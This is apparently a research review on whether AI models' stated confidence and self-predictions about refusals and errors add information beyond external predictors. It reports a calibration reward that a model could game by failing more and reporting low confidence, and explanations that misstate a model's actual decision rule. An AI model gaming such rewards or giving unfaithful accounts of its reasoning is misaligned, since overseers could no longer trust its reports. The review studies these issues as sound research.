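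Their explanation is that faulty code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant. But they tested search only on factual questions and code only on maths, so the subject may matter as well as the tool. Confidence on wrong answers can't show whether the model was still more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The study had no external predictor, so the comparison concerns only calibration.

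Because of this result, an operator's regression needs a separate constant for each type of tool, as it does for each benchmark when benchmarks are pooled. The search version answered 43% of one factual set correctly, and the code version answered 77% of one maths set correctly, so higher confidence could go with lower success in a record that combines the two. The self-assessment's coefficient may also differ between tool types.

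Xuan and colleagues also trained models to state their confidence more accurately. One reward gave a point for a correct answer and subtracted the squared error of the stated confidence. On a set of factual questions, this raised the small search agent's AUC from 0.60 to 0.94 but cut its accuracy from 43% to 22%. Because the reward doesn't penalize a wrong answer given with zero confidence, a model can make its outcomes easier to predict by failing more often and reporting low confidence when it does.

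### Comparisons with outside information

Wang compared two ways of deciding which parts of a task a model should hand to someone else: the model's confidence and an external predictor, its past accuracy in each domain. Handing over everything in a model's weak domains reduced its failures there to 0%, while handing over the same number of items based on low confidence left a failure rate of 32%. However, the comparison counted only failures in weak domains, where the first rule was certain to score 0% because every item was handed over. A fair comparison would also count the failures that the confidence rule prevented in other domains.

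*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) comes closer to testing whether self-assessment adds information beyond an external predictor. Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, worked through household tasks (ALFWorld), text games (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop), and stated its chance of eventual success at every step. Hathidara then trained it to make these forecasts match the outcomes. The external predictor used only the step number and the length of the model's output. The table gives AUCs for the forecasts before and after removing the part that those two measures could explain.

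| | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step number and output length | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Untrained forecast | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Untrained forecast, remainder | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.509 |
| Trained forecast | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Trained forecast, remainder | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |

Step number is a strong predictor of task success because late steps come mostly from runs that fail. The untrained model's confidence added almost no information beyond step number, but the trained model's confidence did add some, even in the two environments where the external predictor was more accurate.

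This is the best evidence here that an agent's stated confidence can add information to an external predictor, but the predictor had no information about how hard each task was. The model had also learned from about 1,000 graded examples in each environment. An external classifier trained on the same examples might have learned the same things, and would be a fairer comparison.

Further experiments suggest that the training mostly taught the model about task difficulty. Hathidara had the agent attempt each ALFWorld task several times. Training made it better at ranking the tasks but not detectably better at telling its successful attempts at a task from its failed ones. Only about 20 tasks had both kinds of attempt, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. On TextWorld, the AUC between attempts at the same task rose by 0.07 over the first three steps (95% interval 0.01 to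 0.13).

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues show how strong an external predictor based on difficulty can be. They ran a nested comparison using 6,727 runs by 17 models on tasks from ten domains. They did not include self-assessments, but a self-assessment would have to pass the same kind of test.

| External information | AUC | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| The same model's other attempts at the task | 0.894 | 0.350 |
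| Transcript of the current run | 0.726 | 0.606 |
| Both | 0.923 | 0.340 |

Reading the whole transcript improved log loss by only 0.010 once the predictor knew how the model's other attempts had gone. Without data on other attempts, predictions from the benchmark's labels for each task's domain and difficulty had an AUC of 0.826, which was also better than predictions from the transcript. An agent that reports growing doubt halfway through a task may therefore tell the operator little more than that the task is hard.

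### The missing regression

Barkan and colleagues' third experiment would be a good place to run the full test, because much of the data already exists. They have a forecast and an outcome for each of 499 tasks, and public records show which of the same tasks other agents solved. For each agent, the regression would be

log-odds of success = α + β1·L(difficulty forecast) + β2·L(share of other agents that succeeded) + β3·L(agent's forecast after its first tool call)

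The difficulty forecast could follow Ge and colleagues and use only the issue text and the repository. Using the issue text alone, their predictor had an AUC of 0.786 on new SWE-bench Verified tasks. That figure isn't comparable with an AUC for one agent because it pools many agents of different ability, and predicting each agent's average success rate for every task already gives an AUC of 0.718. The forecast could also include the reproducible measurements of the repository and the prompt from *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026), but not its measurements of the reference patch.

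The researchers should first fit the regression without the other agents' results (the β2 term), because an operator with a new contract would not have them. If β3, the coefficient on the agent's own forecast, is positive, that forecast is useful to an operator who otherwise has only the difficulty forecast. The researchers should then add the other agents' results to test whether β3 reflects more than shared difficulty. They could also substitute another agent's forecast without collecting new data, because all ten agents made forecasts for the same tasks.

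With 499 tasks, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in log loss of about 0.008. In Bhattacharyya and colleagues' study, stated confidence added 0.01 in pseudo-R² beyond difficulty ratings. If the agent's forecast adds as much and the agent solves half of the tasks, the test would have about a 75% chance of detecting the improvement. Kaddour and colleagues' 100 tasks would be too few. It takes about 185 tasks to detect that a forecast with an AUC of 0.62 improves on the 35% base rate alone. If a difficulty forecast already supplied five-sixths of that improvement, it would take about 1,100 tasks to detect the rest.

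The newest agents in these studies are GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so the figures may not hold for later ones. More capable agents will be harder to test too, because they fail less often. If an agent succeeded on 90% of tasks instead of 50%, and its forecasts separated successes from failures equally well, an equally precise test would need about 1,400 tasks instead of 499. The failures of more capable agents may also be less predictable. Across the 17 models that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, transcripts were less useful for telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task when the model was more capable (a correlation of −0.66).

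## Evidence on refusals and other behaviour

A contract can also fail because the model refuses to do the work. Refusals are easier to study than success on long coding tasks, because a researcher can send a request and see within seconds whether the model refuses.

In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict their own refusals. The 300 requests covered ten sensitive topics, such as weapons, fraud and hate speech, at five harm levels, from safe educational questions (level 1) to clearly harmful requests (level 5). Each request came in three wordings, giving 900 predictions per model. The model first predicted whether it would refuse and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a fresh context, and an automated classifier labelled its response.

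Gondil measures discrimination with d′ ("d-prime"), which comes from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of refused requests for which the model had predicted a refusal. The false-alarm rate is the share of answered requests for which it had predicted one. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, z is about 1 for 84% and −1 for 16%, so a model with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a d′ of about 2, while guessing gives 0. Under the usual assumption of normal distributions with equal spread, the study's values of 2.4 to 3.5 correspond to AUCs of about 0.96 to 0.99.

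The table also shows accuracy according to how often the model refused the different wordings of a request.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 3.51 | 3.25 | 2.40 | 3.29 |
| Accuracy, all requests | 93.0% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 80.0% |
| Consistently answered | 93.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
| Usually answered | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
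| Usually refused | 75.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| Consistently refused | 100% | 96.5% | 95.8% | 98.9% |

Llama has the lowest accuracy but a higher d′ than Sonnet 4.5, because d′ does not measure a general tendency to predict refusals. Llama wrongly predicted a refusal for 31% of the requests it consistently answered.

### Requests near the boundary

All four models predicted their behaviour much less accurately on boundary requests, which they refused in some wordings and answered in others. Each request had three wordings, so a boundary request had one or two refusals, and someone who always predicted its more common outcome would be right 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 did about as well, and Llama did worse. The Claude models were right 75% to 79% of the time, about two standard errors above 67%, given roughly 100 responses each. They may have detected which wordings would lead to a refusal,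 but an outsider comparing the wordings might have too.

Gondil also reports that d′ falls by 40% to 75% at the boundary. For GPT-5.2, it drops from 1.78 on consistently answered requests to 0.51 on usually answered ones. But the model answers all three wordings of a consistently answered request, so there are no refusals from which to calculate a hit rate. A common correction for empty cells sets the missing hit rate to 50%, and with GPT-5.2's false-alarm rate of 3.6% this gives a d′ of about 1.8. The published 1.78 therefore seems to reflect the correction rather than any ability to detect refusals. The fall in accuracy is better evidence of a boundary effect.

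Gondil found almost no requests with a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and concluded that the models' behaviour is rarely ambiguous. But with three responses per request, the only possible rates are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. Measuring ambiguity would take many more responses to each request.

### Partial refusals

The main analysis counts partial refusals as refusals, such as when a model declines the request but offers to help with something related. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, below Llama's, which barely changed (80.0% to 79.7%).

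The models' predictions were the same in both analyses. GPT-5.2 often gives partial refusals, so the stricter rule turns many of its correct refusal predictions into errors. Llama usually either refuses outright or answers. The ranking therefore depends on how each model declines requests as well as how well it predicts its behaviour. An operator could avoid the problem by defining refusal in the prompt, or by asking for separate probabilities of a full and a partial refusal.

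The classifier's labels for these mixed responses matter most but are the least well checked. Gondil spot-checked 100 examples and found complete agreement on clearly safe requests, but notes that boundary cases need a formal human evaluation.

### What harm level alone can predict

The study has no external predictor, but its harm levels can serve as one. Gondil gives refusal rates, apparently for Claude Sonnet 4, of 0.3% at level 3 and 57% at level 4. If Sonnet 4 also answered everything at levels 1 and 2 and refused everything at level 5, it refused 237 of its 900 requests. With the model's reported 60 false alarms and 3 misses, that total reproduces its published d′ of 3.51.

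A simple rule would predict refusal at levels 4 and 5 and an answer at the other levels. The next table compares the errors of this rule and of Sonnet 4 under the same assumptions.

| Harm level | Requests | Refused | Errors by the rule | Errors by Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 1 | 1 | 27 |
| 4 | 150 | 86 | 64 | 31 |
| 1, 2 and 5 | 450 | 150 | 0 | 5 |
| All | 900 | 237 | 65 | 63 |

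The rule is right 92.8% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Sonnet 4, so anyone who can tell a harmless request from a harmful one could achieve most of the model's accuracy.

Sonnet 4's predictions still add information at level 4, where the rule gives every request the same forecast. Using the model's prediction at level 4 and the rule everywhere else would cut the errors to 32, for an accuracy of 96.4%. Since Sonnet 4 made only three misses in total, the likelihood-ratio statistic for adding its prediction at level 4 is at least 58. Even if the three wordings of each request counted as a single observation, the statistic would be about 19, far above the 5% threshold.

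This is a weak test, because level 4 groups together 50 quite different requests. Another model that read the requests might have separated the refusals from the answers just as well.

Gondil proposes trusting the predictions made with the highest confidence and sending the rest to a person. For Sonnet 4.5, those predictions were 98.3% accurate and covered 85% of requests. For Sonnet 4, they were 96.4% accurate and covered 65%. The harm-level rule would do better on Sonnet 4's data, with 99.9% accuracy on the 83% of requests outside level 4. Llama's highest-confidence predictions were only 76.3% accurate, below its overall accuracy.

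### The regression for refusals

A proper test needs an outside forecast that can distinguish between requests at the same harm level. For example, a second model could read each request along with graded examples of the target's past refusals, then state a probability. The regression would be

log-odds of refusal = α(level, topic) + β1·L(second model's forecast) + β2·L(self-assessment)

The first term gives each harm level and topic its own constant. Topic matters because the Claude models were right on 99% to 100% of hate speech requests, while accuracy on weapons ranged from 86% to 92% across the models. The target's yes/no answer and confidence rating have ten possible combinations, and the operator can replace each combination with its past refusal rate, calculated out of fold. If β2 is positive, the researchers can add the share of other models that refused, then run a swap test.

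Nearly all of the requests should be boundary cases, because in other cases the harm level of the request is almost enough to predict whether the model will refuse. The researchers should choose requests for which the external predictor gives a probability of refusal between, for example, 0.2 and 0.8. If they instead chose requests that the model sometimes refuses, they would be using the outcome to select the sample.

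At level 4, Sonnet 4's prediction lowers log loss by about 0.19 compared with harm level alone, an improvement that around 20 independent requests would be enough to detect. If the second model's forecast already provided 90% of that improvement, detecting the rest would take about 200 requests, but Gondil's dataset has only 50 at level 4.

### Learning to predict short answers

Researchers have focused more on rival predictors when studying other behaviour. Much of this work follows the design of *Looking Inward*, in which researchers fine-tuned models on 30,000 examples of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict, without writing out any reasoning, details such as the second character of their response or whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking option. The researchers also trained other models on the same examples, then tested all the models on new datasets.

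| Accuracy | Predicting Llama 3.1 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the other model predicted it, by an average of about 15 percentage points. More training data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%.

Before this training, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 32.6% accuracy, about the same as always giving the most common answer. An operator who asks a model without it can't expect the same advantage.

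The advantage also didn't extend to every behaviour. Llama predicted whether it would change its answer after being asked "Are you sure?" with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted this with 76.5% accuracy. When predicting properties of their longer responses, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write, the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

### The similarity objection

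GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways, so each may simply be a poor predictor of the other. In their study of grammar and word prediction, Song and colleagues controlled for similarity with a regression across pairs of models:

match between A's answers and B's probabilities = a + b·(similarity of A and B) + c·(A and B are the same model)

Introspection would make c positive, but it was not, even among models with at least 70 billion parameters.

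One limitation is that the models' answers correlated only weakly with any model's probabilities. In the grammar experiment, the correlations never exceeded 0.25, even between a model's answers and its own probabilities. The models had also not been trained to predict their own behaviour, so the study doesn't show whether the advantage in *Looking Inward* would remain in a comparison with a near-identical model.

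Another experiment in *Looking Inward* comes close to that comparison. The researchers took a GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, which changed that behaviour. They gave it no new examples of self-prediction. On questions where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. The old and new versions are very similar, so similarity alone doesn't easily explain the difference. But learning Claude's answers could have shifted the predictions and the behaviour in the same direction. A third model that learned from the same answers would be a useful control.

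In their other paper, Song and colleagues tested whether models can report their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote a sentence about a real or fictional creature, then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" if the prompt had asked for a crazy sentence and "low" if it had asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. Other models were just as accurate when they judged the same sentences, but neither they nor the original models did better than chance.

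### Predictions and explanations

Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about privileged access. *Would this change your answer?* looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to real user prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. With the parameters renamed a and b, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

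They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether such edits would change their own and each other's behaviour. For each target model, they trained both predictors on the same 23,944 examples and tested them on about 1,400 to 1,500 new ones. Neither model ever predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on either target and read only the transcript, did at least about as well as all four trained predictors.

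In the study by Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, a model's own explanations helped outsiders predict its judgements more than explanations from other models did. Their result is compatible with the null result for prompt edits, because the studies differ in three important ways:

- In the prompt-edit study, the model had to give a yes/no prediction about itself. Mayne and colleagues' models wrote an explanation, and outsiders made the predictions. A model might describe its criteria usefully without being able to work out what they imply for a new case.
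- The rival in the prompt-edit study had learned from thousands of examples of the target's behaviour. Mayne and colleagues' rivals knew nothing about the target.
- Mayne and colleagues' cases had a handful of listed features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol, and the new case differed in at most two of them. The prompt edits involved a much wider range of causes.

The most important difference is probably how much information the external predictor has about the model. If a model gives unusual weight to a patient's age, its explanation can reveal this to someone who has seen only one of its judgements. A predictor given thousands of those judgements could detect the same pattern without the explanation.

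Blandfort and Pawar found direct evidence that a record of a model's past behaviour can replace its self-assessment. When models saw their own past behaviour on an evaluation, their predictions correlated at 0.19 with what they did next. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same history, predicted the models' behaviour better, with a correlation of 0.28.

But equal training doesn't always remove the advantage. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that trained models explained themselves better than other models could, even more capable ones. One task, which used the same pair of models as the prompt-edit study, was to predict whether removing a hint from a question would change the answer. The researchers who studied prompt edits are unsure why their result differs. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that a model facing a wider range of behaviour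 needs more training before any private information becomes useful. The 2025 study also found that models explained similar models better, so the similarity objection may apply to it too.

Explanations can mislead even when they help on average. In 5% to 15% of Mayne and colleagues' cases, depending on the model, all five outside predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one example, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it avoided intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

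### Self-simulation and the choice of rival

A model could predict its own short answers by self-simulation. *Looking Inward* gives the example of asking a model for the second character of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount". The model could internally work out "Fuji" and then extract the "u". This would explain why the models failed on film reviews, which are too long to work out internally before answering.

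Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation would count as privileged access, because an outsider can't recover the model's answer from the prompt. They don't count it as introspection in a strict sense, because the model would only be doing its ordinary computation and reading off the result, without needing any representation of its own processing. An operator can use the prediction either way, but the distinction matters for other self-reports, because a model that can simulate a one-word answer may still be unable to explain why it gave that answer.

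Whether self-simulation gives the model an advantage depends on what the external predictor is allowed to do. In *Looking Inward*, GPT-4o had to predict Llama's answer from Llama's past behaviour. If the external predictor could run Llama on the original prompt, it could read the second character of the answer with almost perfect accuracy, compared with 48.5% for Llama's own prediction. This would take no more computing than asking Llama to predict itself. The result is therefore not privileged access under the computing-budget definition.

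An external predictor can also be too weak for a fair comparison. Singh and colleagues argue that a model has a built-in advantage at explaining its own activations because it already works with that representation, while another model must first learn to translate it. They see the advantage as a consequence of the architecture rather than evidence of introspection.

A very simple external predictor can sometimes match a model's self-assessment. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which Llama models learned from examples in the prompt to predict labels calculated from their own activations. They trained a linear classifier on the average of the input's word embeddings, before the model had processed them, and it predicted one set of labels at least as well as the models did. When they removed the connection between another set of labels and the meaning of the text, the models'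 accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

They consider an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues the best-controlled positive result. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to choose between options such as flats or refrigerators, using randomly generated weights on their features. The training data contained only the choices, but the weights the model later reported correlated at 0.54 with those it was using. Further training in self-report raised this to 0.74. Reports from a model without the first round of training had a correlation of only 0.10, so the fine-tuned model could not have guessed the weights from common sense. However, an outsider who observed enough choices could estimate the weights with a regression, which is how the researchers measured them.

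The strongest alternative to asking a model whether it will refuse a request is usually to send the request and look at the response. This works for short requests, but a prediction is more valuable for a long task, where the model might work for hours before refusing a particular step. Gondil's experiment didn't include such tasks, and self-simulation is unlikely to help with them, for the same reason that it fails on film reviews.

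## Evidence on errors in answers already given

After the model delivers its code, the operator can ask the model whether the code contains a mistake. Several studies of short answers have used regressions very similar to the encompassing test. However, some of these regressions predict what the model will do next with its answer rather than whether the answer was wrong.

### The model's verdict on its own answer

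In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 trivia questions in three steps:

1. The model gave a short answer and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
2. In a new prompt, it saw its answer and wrote Y if it judged the answer correct or N if it didn't.
3. It then gave what it believed to be the correct answer, which could be the same as before.

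The model's first answers were right 75.5% of the time. It approved 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. When it rejected an answer, that answer was wrong about five times in six.

A logistic regression that predicted this verdict from only the average log-probability of the answer's tokens had an AUC of 0.668. Adding the confidence rating raised the AUC to 0.832, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 839. Among wrong answers, log-probability was no better than guessing (AUC 0.481), while confidence alone had an AUC of 0.737.

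These results show that the model's rating agrees with its later verdict, but not that either is accurate. If the model rates a wrong answer as almost certainly correct and then approves it, the rating has predicted the verdict, but the operator still has a wrong answer. Log-probability is also a narrow comparison because, although it counts as an external predictor, it comes from the model's own computation. A rating that improves on it might still add no information beyond a difficulty rating or another model's opinion.

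The size of the improvement is uncertain too. The AUC for log-probability and actual correctness together is 0.766 in the text, but the AUC for correctness alone is 0.843 in a table. The improvement was smaller for Qwen 2.5 7B, from 0.750 to 0.812. When Gemma judged how two sentences were related, adding confidence gave a likelihood-ratio statistic of only 13.5.

Kumaran and colleagues also trained a probe on Gemma's activations just after the answer in the second prompt. Its AUC for predicting the verdict was 0.986, compared with 0.908 for log-probability, stated confidence and correctness combined. Among wrong answers, the figures were 0.958 and 0.715. The activations therefore contain much information about the verdict that the confidence rating does not. The probe's success is not surprising, though, because its input comes from the same computation that is about to produce the Y or N.

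Gemma could also judge answers it hadn't written. GPT-4o wrote wrong answers to 1,929 of the questions, and Gemma accepted 31% of the plausible ones and 2% of the unrelated ones. Gemma may therefore be relying largely on ordinary knowledge of the subject, which another model could apply to the same answers. The study didn't have a second model judge them.

### Whether the answer was right

Kumaran and colleagues report that a model's stated confidence predicted whether its answers were correct with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.76 for log-probability. They report the two results only separately, so it's unclear whether stated confidence adds any information beyond log-probability.

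A rough estimate suggests that Gemma's stated confidence adds information beyond its average log-probability. Kumaran and colleagues found in their earlier study of how Gemma computes its stated confidence that average log-probability explained 8.4% of the variation in that confidence, which implies a correlation of about 0.29. Part of that correlation arises because both scores tend to be higher for right answers. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread among right and wrong answers, combining them would give an AUC of about 0.81. Log-probabilities are usually skewed, so the real figure could be lower.

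Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. Its stated confidence in the original answers barely predicted which ones (AUC 0.524), so it would be little help to an operator deciding whether to let the model fix its own mistake. The probe predicted them somewhat better (AUC 0.614).

### Difficulty that researchers can set

Researchers can directly control the difficulty of a visual task. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two patches had higher contrast, which of two circles was larger, or whether a shape was more angular or more round. The external predictor was stimulus strength, such as the difference in contrast between the patches.

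The model's signal was the difference between the logits of its two possible answers. Logits are the scores that a model converts into token probabilities, so this difference is the log-odds of one answer against the other. The table gives AUCs for predicting whether the model's answer was right.

| Model and task | Stimulus strength | Logit gap | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, contrast | 0.864 | 0.907 | 0.926 |
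| Gemma 3 12B, contrast | 0.881 | 0.900 | 0.914 |
| Gemma 3 12B, size | 0.612 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Gemma 3 12B, shape | 0.740 | 0.771 | 0.810 |
| Gemma 4 12B, contrast | 0.952 | 0.958 | 0.970 |
| Gemma 4 12B, shape | 0.908 | 0.815 | 0.922 |

In the last row, the logit gap was a much less accurate predictor than stimulus strength, but adding it clearly improved the prediction (likelihood-ratio statistic of 268).

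This test is cleaner than most because the researchers know the stimulus strength exactly. Measuring it again would add nothing, unlike collecting a second noisy difficulty rating. Images of the same strength differed in details such as the position of the circles, so the logit gap could reflect how a particular image affected the model.

A weakness of the shape task is that a rounded square doesn't become round at any objective point, so the researchers set the boundary where each model tended to change its answer. This was 73% of the way from square to circle for Qwen and 38% for Gemma 3. An "error" is therefore an answer that doesn't match the model's own usual boundary.

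A consistent preference for one answer can also make the logit gap look informative. In the contrast task, Gemma 4 tended to answer that the right-hand patch had higher contrast. At a contrast difference of 0.03, its fitted response curve gives 99% accuracy when the right-hand patch has higher contrast, but only 32% when the left-hand patch does. The regression treats these cases as equally difficult. In the left-hand case, the evidence falls close to the model's decision boundary, so the logit gap tends to be small. The gap could therefore identify many errors even if the details of individual images made no difference.

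Gemma 3's contrast result largely avoids both problems. The right answer is a physical fact, and the corresponding success rates are 61% and 71%, so the model had only a mild preference. Adding the logit gap raised the AUC from 0.881 to 0.914, which is good evidence that the gap contains information beyond stimulus strength.

The evidence is weaker for more complex images. Gemini Flash 3 compared the numbers of objects in computer-generated scenes at different levels of blur. Blur alone predicted its errors with an AUC of 0.632, and adding the logit gap raised the AUC to 0.703. The gap still improved predictions after the researchers controlled for features such as crowding. But each of the 1,000 questions appeared at 11 levels of blur, so the gap may partly have identified which questions were easier. The model's results on the same question at other levels of blur would be a stronger external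 predictor.

#### Logits are not reports

None of these regressions tests a self-assessment. The researchers calculated the gap between the logits for answers such as "ROUND" without asking the model how sure it was. A model may have this information in its logits and still be unable to report it.

One experiment did ask Qwen to judge its own answers. After it had compared the contrast of two patches, the researchers told it to withhold its answer unless it had at least a 60% chance of being right. It withheld 88% of its answers, although 91% of those were right. The answers it didn't withhold were right 99.95% of the time. Its decisions followed the logit gap closely, but it was far more cautious than the instruction required. The researchers didn't test whether these decisions predicted correctness better than stimulus strength did.

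### Stated confidence and commitment

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested stated confidence and log-probability together as predictors of both correctness and the model's later behaviour. Four models answered 2,000 factual questions from SimpleQA and 500 harder ones from MMLU-Pro, all in multiple-choice format and without written reasoning. In a separate call, each model rated its confidence in the answer. It later saw the answer again and chose whether to commit to it or abstain, in which case the user would be told "I don't know". The rating prompt didn't mention this choice.

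Kumaran fitted one regression to predict correctness and another to predict abstention. Both used calibrated log-probability and two confidence ratings, one on a ten-level scale and one from 0 to 100. The table shows how much of each regression's pseudo-R² came from one kind of signal alone, with ranges across the eight combinations of model and dataset.

| | Predicting correctness | Predicting abstention |
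|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 42% to 87% | 0.5% to 24%, median 11% |
| Stated confidence | Median 2% | 16% to 64%, median 34% (stronger rating) |

Stated confidence was therefore a good predictor of whether the model would stand by its answer, but it added little to log-probability in predicting whether the answer was right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also found that stated confidence predicted abstention beyond calibrated log-probability in every model tested. This helps explain Gemma's trivia results, since a verdict of Y and a decision to commit are both ways of standing by an answer.

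The 2% figure probably understates how much the ratings add to predictions of correctness, because both ratings were in the same regression and anything they had in common didn't count as unique to either. Kumaran's second analysis avoids this problem by using one rating at a time, removing the part that a linear regression on log-probability explains, and testing the remainder. For the ten-level rating, the remainder had a median AUC of 0.64 for abstention and 0.49 for correctness.

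The remainder can carry useful information in individual combinations even when its median AUC is near 0.5. Across the eight combinations, its AUC for correctness ranged from 0.40 to 0.58. An AUC of 0.40 ranks answers as well as 0.60 does if the order is reversed, and even with 500 questions it is more than three standard errors below 0.5. A regression could use this by giving the rating a negative coefficient, but Kumaran tested only for a positive relationship across the eight combinations.

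These results seem to conflict with the estimate that stated confidence would improve on log-probability for Gemma's trivia answers. The type of question may explain the difference. In a multiple-choice test, log-probability measures how likely the model is to choose each listed option. In a free-form answer, it also depends on the wording, because the model can divide probability among several phrasings of the same fact. A confidence rating could therefore add more information for free-form answers.

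Log-probability is also less useful when a model reasons before answering. In four of the seven comparisons with reasoning models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than log-probability did, though stated confidence still predicted abstention better than correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. An operator using a reasoning model should therefore test its stated confidence rather than assume that log-probability makes it redundant.

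### Stated confidence against external predictors

Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, came closer to the operator's test. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B answered open-ended versions of questions from three academic and medical benchmarks. The researchers predicted whether each answer was right from three kinds of evidence:

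- Coverage measures how often the correct answer appeared in lists of possible answers from Gemini or Claude.
- Geometry measures how close the model's written reasoning came to one of those possible answers in an embedding, and how well five attempts agreed.
- Stated confidence is the model's rating from 0 to 100 after it has seen its own reasoning.

The analysis covered 18 settings, one for each combination of benchmark, answering model and list-writing model, with about 200 questions each. In likelihood-ratio tests, coverage added information beyond the other two predictors in all 18 settings and geometry did in 16, but stated confidence did in only six. The median AUC on new answers was 0.80 with coverage and geometry, and 0.78 with all three predictors. Adding stated confidence raised the AUC in eight settings, lowered it in seven and left it unchanged in three.

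On medical questions, adding Claude's ratings raised the AUC from 0.81 to 0.86 with lists written by Claude, and from 0.84 to 0.86 with lists written by Gemini. An operator can't assume that a result for one model and subject will hold for another.

The test may still have missed a useful contribution in the other 12 settings. With 200 questions, an improvement must be about 0.02 in log loss for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is roughly three times what stated confidence added to difficulty ratings in the study by Bhattacharyya and colleagues.

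Coverage is also an unusually strong external predictor, because calculating it requires the correct answer. An operator couldn't use it on a new question, but researchers can use it, like other models' results, to control for shared difficulty. However, the same model judged both coverage and the correctness of the answers, so its grading mistakes could make coverage look more accurate than it is. In six of the 18 settings, the model that wrote the lists also answered the questions.

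### The regressions that are still missing

The next table shows the main combinations that researchers have tested for answers already given.

| Signal | What it had to improve on | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Log-probability | Model's verdict | Large improvement on trivia (Kumaran and colleagues) |
| Probe | Log-probability, stated confidence and correctness | Model's verdict | Large improvement (Kumaran and colleagues) |
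| Stated confidence | Log-probability | Abstention | Clear improvement (Kumaran) |
| Stated confidence | Log-probability | Correctness | Little on average without reasoning (Kumaran) |
| Logit gap | Stimulus strength | Correctness | Improvement on simple visual tasks (Kumaran and colleagues) |
| Stated confidence | Another model's difficulty ratings | Correctness | Small improvement (Bhattacharyya and colleagues) |
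| Stated confidence | Coverage and geometry | Correctness | Improvement in 6 of 18 settings (Boubnovski Martell and colleagues) |

None of these studies compares a model's stated confidence with the judgment of a second model that reads the same answer and assesses whether it is right. This is the most important missing comparison for the operator, because a second model can also review finished code. It would also show whether the first model's stated confidence gives any information about its mistakes that another reader can't find.

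Kumaran's SimpleQA data would be a good place to run this test. It already includes the share of 20 GPT-4o attempts that were right on each question, but Kumaran used this measure of difficulty only to study abstention. The regression would be

log-odds of being right = α + β1·L(GPT-4o's success rate) + β2·L(second model's judgement) + β3·L(log-probability) + β4·L(stated confidence)

The test needs no new data except the second model's judgements. For the three models other than GPT-4o, the first term controls for another model's results. With 2,000 questions, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of about 0.002 in log loss. The researchers should first run the test without the log-probability term, since many operators can't get log-probabilities, then add the term to see whether stated confidence still helps.

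## Combining the predictions and deciding when to defer

If the regression shows that the self-assessment adds information, the operator must still combine the two forecasts for each new task into one probability to act on. The operator must also decide when the self-assessment should overrule the outside forecast, since a significant coefficient doesn't show when it should.

### Four ways to merge two forecasts

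As before, f1 is the outside forecast and f2 is the self-assessment, but both are now recalibrated on past results. The usual ways to merge them into one forecast q are:

- Fixed average: q = (f1 + f2)/2
- Weighted average: q = (1 − w)·f1 + w·f2, with w estimated from past tasks
- Logistic regression: L(q) = α + β1·L(f1) + β2·L(f2), where L is the log-odds
- Recalibrated average: L(q) = a + b·L(m), where m is the fixed average

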